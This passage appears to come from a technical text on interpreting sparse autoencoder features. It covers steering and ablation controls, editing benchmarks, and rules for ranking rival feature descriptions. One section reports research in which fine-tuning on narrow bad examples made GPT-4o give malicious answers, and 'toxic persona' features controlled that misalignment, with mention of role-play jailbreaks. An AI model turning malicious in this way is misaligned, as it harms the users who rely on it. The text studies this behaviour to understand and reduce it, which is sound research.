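When the researcher drops the error, more than a third of the apparent effect is unrelated to the feature. In real dictionaries, the error can be far larger than any one feature's contribution. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs that explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active features per token. If 300 features explain 65% of the variance, the average feature accounts for about 0.2%, while the error accounts for 35%.

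Comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one would give the right answer in this example because the score is a sum. Real layers do more than add, so the same comparison would measure the feature's effect in a model that the reconstruction has already damaged.

Keeping the error also has a drawback. If the dictionary failed to capture some of the model's information about corrections, that information stays in $e$. Ablating the "wait" feature might then have little effect because the model can still use the information in $e$.

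### Controls

A null edit runs the whole procedure without changing any feature's activation. The output should stay exactly the same if the reconstruction error is added back. Without it, any change in the output measures the damage from reconstruction. Moving the model's activations in a random direction, by the same amount as the real edit, shows how much of the edit's effect comes from disturbing the model at all.

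The new activation should also be one the feature could naturally have. With a bias of −2.5, the "wait" feature's activation is 2.5 on a correction and 0.5 on an ordinary use of the word, but never 0 when the word is present. Lowering the activation from 2.5 to 0.5 therefore tests the difference a correction makes, while setting it to 0 also removes the response to the word. Even a natural value can create an unnatural state if it wouldn't normally occur alongside the other active features.

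Off-target effects are changes that a feature's description doesn't predict. For instance, a researcher who measured only whether the "wait" feature promotes restated steps could miss an equally large effect on commas, and that effect would favour the description based on the word. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an off-target effect makes a claim less specific but doesn't refute the intended effect. They recommend choosing controls to suit the claim instead of running every control each time.

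### The Golden Gate Bridge

In the best-known steering result, Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its natural maximum activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They had based their description of the feature only on texts that activate it, then steered the model in contexts where the feature was inactive. The result therefore tested the description against evidence they hadn't used to write it.

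The result is evidence against the hypothesis that the feature fires on mentions of the bridge but has no effect on the output. It is also evidence against interpreting the feature as "bridges" or "San Francisco", since steering would then more likely have made the model talk about other bridges or the city. But it doesn't show whether the feature is about the bridge or its name. The evidence on that comes from what activates the feature, which includes images of the bridge and mentions of it in other languages. Steering also doesn't settle whether the weak activations on other landmarks are part of the feature's content, because at ten times the maximum activation, the main component of the decoder direction could easily hide the effect of a smaller one.

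Steered output that fits one description of a feature can fit others too. Templeton and colleagues also steered with a feature for transit infrastructure, which fires on trains, ferries and tunnels. Setting it to five times its maximum activation made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise wouldn't have. So a mention of a bridge is weak evidence that a feature is about bridges, or that it is about transit infrastructure.

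A better test uses a prompt for which rival descriptions of a feature predict different answers. Another of their features fires on the names of functions that add numbers. When they raised it to five times its maximum on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. This is good evidence against the description "arithmetic in general". It is weaker evidence against the idea that the feature just promotes "3", because the model wrote the answer first and could have made up an explanation to fit. Repeating the test on code that multiplies 4 by 7 would help distinguish an addition feature from one that promotes "3", since only the addition feature should produce 11.

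### OpenAI's persona features

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features responsible in OpenAI's GPT-4o. From a dictionary of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activations had risen most after such fine-tuning and steered the original model with each one. For the 40 with the strongest effects, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They then kept the ten that best controlled misaligned answers.

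They named the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature, but different evidence suggests different labels:

| Evidence | Natural label |
|---|---|
| Top texts are mostly quotations from morally questionable characters | Offensive speech |
| Promoted tokens include "killing", "attackers" and "executions" | Violence |
| Steered answers sound like a comically evil character | A villain |

Wang and colleagues chose the persona reading partly because, among jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), the feature fires most strongly on those that ask the model to play a character. Steering with the feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make its answers less factually accurate, so the feature isn't about bad answers in general. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

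The villainous answers don't rule out that the feature represents "offensive speech", since a model that predicts an offensive quotation will write one. A better test would use harmless small talk from a villain, which is neither offensive nor violent. This could be compared with a neutral news report of a murder, which describes violence without that kind of character.

For some of the other features, the label based on the top texts doesn't predict the effect of steering. One is labelled "first person narrative" and another is described as a mixture of fiction and narration, yet steering with either produces misaligned answers. Either these labels leave out something important, or strong steering makes the features do something they don't normally do.

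Wang and colleagues also steered the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction, which reduced misalignment. This supports the claim that these directions matter in those models. However, they subtracted the direction at every token, whether or not the feature was active there. This differs from removing the feature's contribution, and it could push the model towards an opposite behaviour.

### Effects through an unused route

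Even a well-controlled edit that uses natural values can change the answer without revealing how the model normally reaches it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply returns its input. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then combines them:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ combines these two entries, which the network doesn't use. The hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ for an input of 1 and $(5, 0, 5)$ for an input of 5. Copying the component along $v$ from the second run into the first gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

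The output is exactly what it would be if $v$ carried the input, even though $h_3$ never changed. The edit read the difference between the runs from an entry that the output ignores and wrote it to one that is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient, partly by tracking the position of the repeated name. Earlier research had found that one block of neurons contributed little to this. The researchers nevertheless searched that block for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names had switched places. They measured how much each transfer reduced the model's preference for the correct name:

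| What they copied from the other sentence | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The whole block's activations | −8% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that later layers ignore | 0% |
| Only the remaining part | 13.5% |

If the direction carried the position signal in normal use, removing the part that later layers ignore should have had little effect. It did have little effect for a direction that Makelov and colleagues found elsewhere in the model, where the reduction was 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after. They accept that the block could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they find this implausible because they expect directions like the first one in almost every block between two parts of a model that exchange information.

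An SAE feature could have the same fault if its encoder read information that later layers ignore and its decoder wrote to a normally inactive direction. Reconstruction training gives some protection against this, because adding a component that the original vectors never have increases the error. The protection is limited, since Korznikov and colleagues could edit the model's answers about as well using dictionaries with largely random decoder directions as using fully trained ones.

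### Features the model can do without

Ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose two features both signal a correction, and later layers predict a restated step if either is active. Removing either feature alone would leave the prediction unchanged, but removing both would stop it. Makelov and colleagues cite research in which normally inactive parts of a language model took over when researchers removed another part.

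Dictionary training can split one property across several features, so removing one of them may have no effect because the others replace it. A lack of effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature is unused, unless the researcher has also removed the features that could replace it. But removing a group of features can also remove more than the property being tested, because a feature that has absorbed a general property also carries a specific one. For instance, ablating the feature for the word "short" removes information about both the word and its first letter.

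### A city's country, language and continent

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark behind the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used. They run Llama 2 7B on "Paris is in the continent of" but set the chosen features to their values in a sentence about Tokyo. If those features represent the continent, the answer should change to "Asia". With the same edit, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

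The score is the average of two rates: how often the intended answer changes correctly, and how often the other answers stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 50, because it would never change the intended answer and always preserve the others. For cities and other entities that weren't used to choose the features, SAE features scored 48.6, slightly worse than no edit. The best supervised method scored 60.1, and replacing the entire vector scored 40.5. The SAE score may be low partly because Huang and colleagues replaced the original vector with the SAE's reconstruction, which dropped the reconstruction error. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that uses some of the same data, also balances the questions so that half the edits should leave the answer unchanged.

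All five supervised methods struggled to separate country from language, but language and continent were separable. The model may still distinguish a country from its language. If it derives the language from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. The benchmark would count that as a failure to isolate the country, even though a correct description of a country feature predicts the change in language. Deciding whether an off-target effect is a fault therefore requires some idea of how the model derives one attribute from another.

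### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

A low editing score could mean that the dictionary is poor or that no dictionary could do better. To tell these apart, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary from known properties. They returned to the sentences about Mary and John, which vary in the repeated name, the other name and their order. The vector for each value, such as "the other name is Mary", is the average activation vector over sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. To replace Mary with Alex as the other name, they subtract the vector for Mary and add the one for Alex.

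They compared each edited activation with activations from a real sentence that had the new value, and counted how often the model predicted the same next word from both. To give SAEs a similar task, they let each edit remove one feature and add one. They also measured how much of the original vector each edit replaced. Without this check, a dictionary with a separate feature for every combination of the two names and their order would look perfect, even though each edit would overwrite all three properties.

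Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs trained on these sentences came close to it, especially when the researchers chose the features that best produced each edit, regardless of what those features seemed to mean. Choosing features by how well their activations matched the property was less effective, which suggests that the feature that best fits a description isn't always the best one for changing the property described. SAEs trained on general web text also did worse, so the TopK result depends on a dictionary made for one narrow task.

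### Separate features with shared effects

Features can look separate in activation tests and still have overlapping effects. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (December 2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences generated to vary in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could control how strongly any two of these properties were correlated in the SAE's training data. Most features responded to only one of the four properties, but each property was spread over at least ten features.

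For steering, they chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on each value of a property, such as "past tense", and raised it to five times its maximum while keeping the reconstruction error. Classifiers on the model's last layer then measured the change $\Delta$ in the log-probability of every value. Selectivity compares the intended effect with all the effects on other properties:

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}$$

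Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of twelve settings. At 0.25, the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. That total is spread over seven to nine other values, so the average unintended effect is about half the size of the intended one. Training the SAE on strongly correlated properties made little difference in most settings, so correlations in its training data don't fully explain the unintended effects.

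When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features didn't interfere with each other. But each feature still affected several properties. Labels can therefore distinguish two features without describing everything that steering with either one will change.

The study doesn't show that the features' descriptions are wrong. The researchers chose features for their effects, and other features may detect each property better. Five times the maximum activation is also far outside the normal range, and later layers may respond differently to ordinary activations.

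### Control and content

People who want to change a model's behaviour may do better without a dictionary. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares ways of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score combines how often the model uses the right language with how relevant its answers are. The simplest vector, a difference of means (the average activation vector for the target language minus the average for the source language), scored 84.5. An SAE version, which takes the same difference between average feature activations and decodes it, scored 42.3. Asking in English for the target language scored 67.7.

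The algebra shows what the SAE version leaves out. Let $\Delta x$, $\Delta f$ and $\Delta e$ be the differences between the two languages in average vectors, feature activations and reconstruction errors. Then

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta f = \Delta x - \Delta e$$

Before scaling, the SAE version is therefore the plain difference minus whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The scaling also differs. *CLaS-Bench* sets the length of $\Delta f$ before decoding it but sets the length of $\Delta x$ directly, so the same nominal strength can change the activations by different amounts. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the best settings were at different layers, and that SAEs were available for only some layers. The comparison is good evidence for using the plain difference to control language, but it can't isolate the quality of the dictionary. It also provides little evidence about any feature's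 description, because neither method used one.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, come closer to testing a description by its effects. They check whether steering towards a concept such as animals produces only animals, and whether it produces a full range of them instead of just mammals. Failing these checks would count against a label as too narrow or too broad, respectively. But across six concepts and four models, none of the ten methods consistently did better than a prompt.

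A prompt can control a model's output without identifying any internal state, so controlling the output doesn't require knowing what a state represents. Editing a feature's activation can also work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Conversely, a feature can be about a property and still be a poor tool for changing it, because other features carry the same information or because its normal effect is small.

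If the "wait" feature is about the word alone and only promotes "wait", steering with it would still produce more corrections. The model's output becomes part of its input, and a calculation followed by "Wait" usually leads to a correction. That would be enough for someone who wants the model to check its work. To find out whether the feature is about corrections, a researcher would have to prevent the model from writing "wait" and see whether steering still made corrections more common.

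## How rival descriptions of one feature are ranked

Several descriptions of a feature can pass the same tests. Neuronpedia lists two for one GPT-2 feature: "detailed explanations or descriptions within text" and "the term 'description' and its variations". The feature promotes tokens such as "description" and "descriptions", which fit the second label, but also "synopsis" and "specifications", which fit the first. Choosing the better label requires a standard for comparing them.

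### Keeping the best of many

The simplest rule is to write many descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research group Transluce applied this rule to all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Their explainer model wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron from its top examples, using a different selection of examples each time. They scored every description by simulation on new texts, 20 that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones.

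Five of the candidates for one neuron show how much they can differ:

| Candidate (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability or reliability | 0.08 |
| Technical words set apart in the text | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |

Only one of these descriptions is any good, so a pipeline that wrote a single description would probably have failed. Across neurons, the best score rose with the number of candidates along a nearly perfect power law, so researchers can estimate the gain from adding candidates. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. But Choi and colleagues had optimised the automatic descriptions for this kind of score, which gives those descriptions an advantage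 unrelated to understanding the neuron.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, keep the highest-scoring of three candidate descriptions of each feature. The score is the description's F1 at distinguishing 100 texts that activate the feature strongly from 100 that activate it weakly. They use SAE features to find what predicts an outcome, such as which headlines people click on, so each description becomes a hypothesis about the outcome.

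The choice of texts affects which description ranks highest. Suppose the "wait" feature fires at 2.5 on corrections and at 0.5 on other uses of the word, and a description has to pick out the 100 strong texts from 100 weak ones. "The word 'wait'" fits all 200 texts, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. "'Wait' opening a correction" fits only the strong texts, so its F1 is 1. If the feature had been silent on the second hundred texts, "the word 'wait'" would also have had an F1 of 1.

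Movva and colleagues also prove a result that suggests a slightly different rule. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature fires and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the description fits, and let $Y$ be an outcome between 0 and 1. The feature's predictive value is $S(Z) = |\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]|$, and the description's is $S(\hat{Z})$, defined the same way. Then

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \;\le\; \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall},\, \text{precision})}{\min(P(\hat{Z}=0),\, P(Z=0))}$$

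If recall is 0.9, precision is 0.8, and both the feature and the described property are absent from 95% of texts, the bound is $0.2/0.95 \approx 0.21$. If the feature's predictive value is 0.30, the description's is then at least 0.09. Only the lower of precision and recall appears in the bound, which is a reason to rank descriptions by that lower score instead of by F1. The two rules can disagree. A description with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.6 ranks above one that scores 0.7 on both by F1 (0.75 against 0.7), but below it by the lower score (0.6 against 0.7).

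### Choosing and reporting on the same data

When many descriptions are tested, the highest score is partly luck. Suppose 25 descriptions are each correct for 70% of all texts, and a researcher tests them on 100. Each measured score varies around 0.70 with a standard deviation of about 0.046. If the errors are independent, the best of the 25 will score about 0.79 on average, but its expected score on new texts is still 0.70. With three candidates and 200 texts, luck adds only about 0.03. Candidates from one explainer also tend to make the same mistakes, which further reduces the effect.

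A description's reported score should come from texts that were not used to choose it. Choi and colleagues divide their corpus into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing among them and one for the final scores. Movva and colleagues test their chosen hypotheses on data they had set aside, and 45 of 60 still predicted the outcome after a correction for multiple tests. This shows that the descriptions are useful for prediction, although another description of the same feature might have done as well.

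A rule's score can be accurate even when the rule was chosen after seeing the data. Chen found the second mark-counting rule by looking at the results, and it scored 0.905 on the original features and almost the same on new ones. The rule was simple and was chosen using hundreds of features, so chance could have raised its original score only a little.

Scoring the descriptions again on new texts doesn't correct faults in the scoring method, and picking the highest-scoring description makes the effect of those faults worse. If a scorer rates broad descriptions too highly, the best of 25 will often be the broadest, and it will score highest again on the new texts for the same reason.

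### Matching features to a list of properties

Researchers can take candidate descriptions from properties that people have already labelled in a dataset, instead of asking a language model for them. Klotz and colleagues used F1 to match these labelled attributes to features. A larger dictionary produces more matches by chance, so they subtracted the score that the same search gives on an untrained SAE of the same size.

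This procedure finds the feature that best matches a given property, but that feature may match another property better. For example, the best feature for "sports ball" may be a closer match for "tennis". To label a feature, a researcher has to compare how well it matches every property on the list, and the right property may not be on the list.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the probability that a feature is more active on an example with the property than on one without it. This requires no threshold for "active", but it can't distinguish a property from a special case that activates the feature more strongly. The "wait" feature is always more active on "wait" than on other words, and always more active on "wait" in a correction than on anything else, so both descriptions score 1.

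### Descriptions that fit many features

All these rules rank descriptions for one feature at a time, so the top-ranked description can fit dozens of other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this a collision and measures it in a public set of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had described. The experts used only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. They gave 101 features the description "plural nouns".

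McCann measures how far a description narrows down which feature it belongs to. If there are $N$ features and $n_a$ of them have the description $a$, the information in bits is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits. The descriptions provide 6.65 bits, or 70%. With 2.85 bits missing, a reader who knows a feature's description must still choose among about $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ features on average. The description "plural nouns", which 101 features share, accounts for almost a third of the shortfall, since $\tfrac{101}{722}\log_2 101 \approx 0.93$.

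These features aren't a random sample. Nearly all of the most common descriptions concern singular and plural nouns and verbs, so collisions may be rarer among features chosen at random. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to collide even more but hasn't measured them. The counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 746 after removing the one duplicate McCann mentions, not 722, but a difference of 24 features would hardly change the pattern.

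One proposed remedy divides a description's detection score by the number of features that share it. "Plural nouns", shared by 100 features, would lose 99% of its score. This is too crude for ranking, because rewording the description as "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty without adding any information.

The discrimination score is a better idea. For a feature $f$ with description $E$, the researcher finds the $k$ features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each such neighbour $g$, the researcher then draws pairs of texts: $t^+$, on which $f$ fires and $g$ doesn't, and $t^-$, on which $g$ fires and $f$ doesn't. A judge model reads the description and estimates the probability $J(t, E)$ that the feature fires on each text. The score is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order:

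$$S_{\text{disc}}(f, E) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big[\,J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\,\big]$$

Suppose $f$ is a feature for the word "wait" and its neighbour $g$ is a feature for corrections. Then $t^+$ might be "Wait for the bell" and $t^-$ might be "No, 17 × 6 is 102." The judge orders these texts correctly when given the description "the word 'wait'", but reverses them when given "a writer correcting a step". The method therefore finds texts that have only one of two correlated properties, without anyone having to think of them first.

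If a description fits both features, the judge has to guess, and McCann expects a score of about 0.5. But the formula as written counts an exact tie as a failure, so a judge that gives both texts the same probability would produce a score of 0. Ties should count as half. McCann proposes the score but hasn't tried it on real features. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge would read 64 texts per feature.

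### Two features, one content

An obvious objection to penalising shared descriptions is that two features can be about the same property. Of the 106 descriptions that the experts used more than once, 60 occur in at least two layers. McCann argues that features in different layers that share a description must be distinct parts of the mechanism, because an SAE feature belongs to one layer. But this doesn't show that they differ in content. A model may well detect plural nouns early on and pass the result from layer to layer. McCann accepts that some shared descriptions may be harmless in this way and leaves separating them from the rest to later work.

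A description can fail to single out one feature without misdescribing it. If two features fire on the same texts and have the same effects, "plural nouns" can be correct for both, and their layer and index numbers tell them apart. If they fire on the same texts but have different effects, the description is right about the inputs but leaves out something about the output. This was the case with the two features for "green", which could be told apart only by the later features they influenced. If two features fire on different texts, the description can't fit both exactly.

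The experts' notes suggest that the third case is common. The experts qualify "plural nouns" with remarks such as "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages", or add that a feature predicts "are" and "were". If a feature fires on plural nouns only in algebra, "plural nouns" is the wrong description, and ordinary hard negatives, such as plural nouns in a recipe, would reveal the error. McCann's claim that detection tests cannot detect collisions is therefore strictly true only for features that fire on the same texts, and for those the shared description may not be a mistake.

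The discrimination score correctly gives no penalty when two features always fire on the same tokens, because there are no pairs to test. It is less reliable for near-copies. If two features each fire on 1,000 tokens and share 980 of them, the score depends only on the 40 tokens where they differ. Those differences may be noise, so a good description could score 0.5. A researcher should check how often the two features disagree before treating a low score as a fault in the description.

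### A general property or its special case

The discrimination score also fails when one feature fires only where another does. If $f$ fires on "wait" only when it opens a correction, and $g$ fires on every "wait", no text activates $f$ without activating $g$, so $t^+$ doesn't exist. Choosing between a general property and its special case needs a different comparison.

F1 seems suited to this, since it punishes descriptions for being too broad and too narrow. But its verdict depends on the corpus. Suppose a feature fires on every correction and on a share $q$ of all other reasoning steps, and that there are $r$ other steps for each correction. Comparing the two F1 scores shows that "reasoning in general" wins if

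$$q > \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1+r}}$$

"Reasoning in general" ranks higher once $q$ exceeds 25% in a corpus with eight other steps for each correction, but only once $q$ exceeds 41% in a corpus with one. A feature with $q = 30\%$ would therefore be called a reasoning feature in the first corpus and a correction feature in the second, although "every correction and 30% of other reasoning steps" is true of it in both.

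Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested how often choosing a label by F1 gives the wrong one. They trained SAEs on artificial clusters of points, treating each cluster as a property. For each property, they found the group of features that matched it best, then labelled that group with whichever property fitted it best. They called a property a parent if the features that fire on all of it also fire together on all of a second property. They called the second property a child if it was not itself a parent. The label was wrong for 80–83% of parents and 2.5–4.8% of children. In about 70% of cases, the wrong label was the other property that the features covered most fully.

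This is an indirect reason for caution about general properties. Nobody had defined any cluster as a special case of another. The nesting came from the shapes of the regions in which the features fire, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an apparent hierarchy among features may have nothing to do with meaning.

Their study of 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B used nested properties, such as tokens that start with "st" and tokens that start with "s". For each prefix, they took the most selective feature that fires on at least 70% of its tokens. Among 58,104 nested pairs, the narrower prefix's feature fired on a proper subset of the broader prefix's feature's tokens in only 0.8%. In 39%, the features chosen for the two prefixes fired on the same tokens, as with "wa" and "w", so it was unclear which prefix they were about.

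Often neither of the rival descriptions was right. The feature for "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", and Zhang and colleagues describe such features as roughly "the letter near the start". A rule they fitted for it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. Testing on held-out tokens protects against luck, but the score still made the rule look much better than it was.

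### What extra words have to earn

A longer description can nearly always fit better, so a ranking needs some way to charge for length. One way is to count the bits needed to tell someone exactly where a feature fires. The message has two parts: the description, and a correction for each text where it gives the wrong answer. If a fraction $p$ of $n$ answers are wrong, listing the corrections takes about

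$$n\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With 200 test items, encoding the errors takes 94 bits at an error rate of 10% and 57 bits at 5%, so halving the errors saves about 36 bits. If each word takes 12 bits, enough to pick one from a list of 4,096, this saving offsets about three more words. A four-word description with 10% errors and a seven-word description with 5% errors therefore have nearly the same total length, at 142 and 141 bits.

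The same sum partly answers the disjunction problem, because every extra "or" lengthens the description. Adding "or 'hmm'" adds 24 bits. If the original description makes 20 errors in 200, the addition is worthwhile only if it removes at least seven of them. Removing one error would save only 3 bits, so "hmm" would be better treated as an exception.

However, the penalty for length matters less as the evidence grows. With 20,000 test items, the same improvement saves 3,650 bits, enough for about 300 words, so any real improvement is worth stating. Counting bits therefore protects mainly against fitting a description to a handful of examples. It doesn't give a reason to prefer short labels for thoroughly tested features, although people may still want short labels because they are easier to read.

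Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, put this trade-off into a wider list of explanatory virtues, drawn from the philosophy of science. These are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They regard three as the most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that wasn't available when someone wrote the explanation) and being hard to vary. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit improves

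$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ measures complexity. With logarithms to base 2 and 12 bits per word, this is the calculation above with the sign reversed. "'Wait' or 'hmm'" is easy to vary if dropping "or 'hmm'" raises the total.

The formula leaves the choice of $k$ open, and different choices give different rankings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its statement, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. "The word 'wait'" and "expressions of hesitation" are both three words long, but a program to detect the word is one line, while one to detect hesitation would need a long list of phrases or a language model. Word counts also depend on vocabulary, because someone who doesn't know the term "backtracking" may need five words to express the same idea.

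A short description isn't necessarily enlightening, either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the same two authors, notes that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. The paper treats a proper measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open problem.

### Ranking the four candidates

Researchers have no agreed rule for ranking rival descriptions of a feature. Paulo and Belrose find only weak consensus even about which benchmarks to use for interpretability, and the virtues used to judge descriptions have no set weights. Researchers can still compare the results side by side.

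Suppose the "wait" feature has the same activations as before and also makes corrections more likely. A researcher runs four tests, with these invented results:

| Description | Held-out text (of 200) | Hard negatives (of 50) | Edited inputs (of 5) | Output effects (of 20) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "wait" | 200 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Expressions of hesitation | 193 | 40 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
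| A writer correcting a step | 189 | 35 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Reasoning in general | 100 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The held-out texts are worked solutions, half of which activate the feature. The hard negatives are similar passages without "wait", including some with "hmm" and some with corrections. The edited inputs are the five short texts about 17 × 6. These three columns show how often each description correctly predicts whether the feature fires. For the output test, the researcher amplifies the feature on 20 prompts while preventing the model from writing "wait", and a judge picks the description that best fits each continuation.

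"Reasoning in general" cannot rank first under any weighting of the columns, because it is no shorter than "the word 'wait'" and does worse on all four tests. It gets 100 correct answers on held-out text because it accepts everything.

The order of the other descriptions depends on the purpose. "The word 'wait'" is the better description for predicting when the feature will fire. "A writer correcting a step" is better for someone who wants to amplify the feature, because that is what the model will do more of. Averaging the test scores doesn't settle the order, because the result depends on the weights. The word scores 78% and the correction 72% if each test counts equally, but the correction leads by 71% to 64% if the output test counts double. Choosing the weights is partly a choice between theories of content, because the output scores are irrelevant on a purely causal account but decide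 between correlated properties on Shea's criterion.

Suppose two descriptions of a feature, "expressions of hesitation" and "a writer correcting a step", are tested on held-out text. They disagree on eight texts, and "expressions of hesitation" is right on six of them, which gives it four more correct answers overall. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven 29% of the time, so the result should be reported as a tie. Testing more texts of the kind on which the descriptions disagree could break the tie.

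Much of the conflict comes from asking for one label. The label "Fires on 'wait', promotes corrections" is five words long, predicts the inputs as well as "the word 'wait'" does, and names the effect the judge saw. It scores at least as well as "a writer correcting a step" in every column.

The pair still leaves out the difference in activation strength. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", because they found that the strongest activations account for only part of a neuron's influence. For this feature, the sum would be 0.5 × "the word 'wait'" + 2 × "'wait' opening a correction", which gives 0.5 for an ordinary use and 2.5 for a correction. A weighted sum suits a feature that responds to one property and responds more when a second is present.

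Two separate descriptions are better for a feature with two unrelated triggers. Suppose a feature fires on "wait" and on the names of rivers. A weighted sum would be misleading because the two triggers never work together, and a single phrase covering both would be too vague to test. The agent system SAGE outputs separate descriptions in such cases, since it keeps every hypothesis that passes its tests. Each description has to account for activations that the other misses.

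Some ties will remain whatever the researcher does. No edited text can separate "a writer correcting a step" from "a passage that reads like a correction", and the two descriptions would have identical entries in the first three columns. Steering would probably not separate them either. Choosing the shorter description would simplify the dashboard, but that description would be no more likely to be true.
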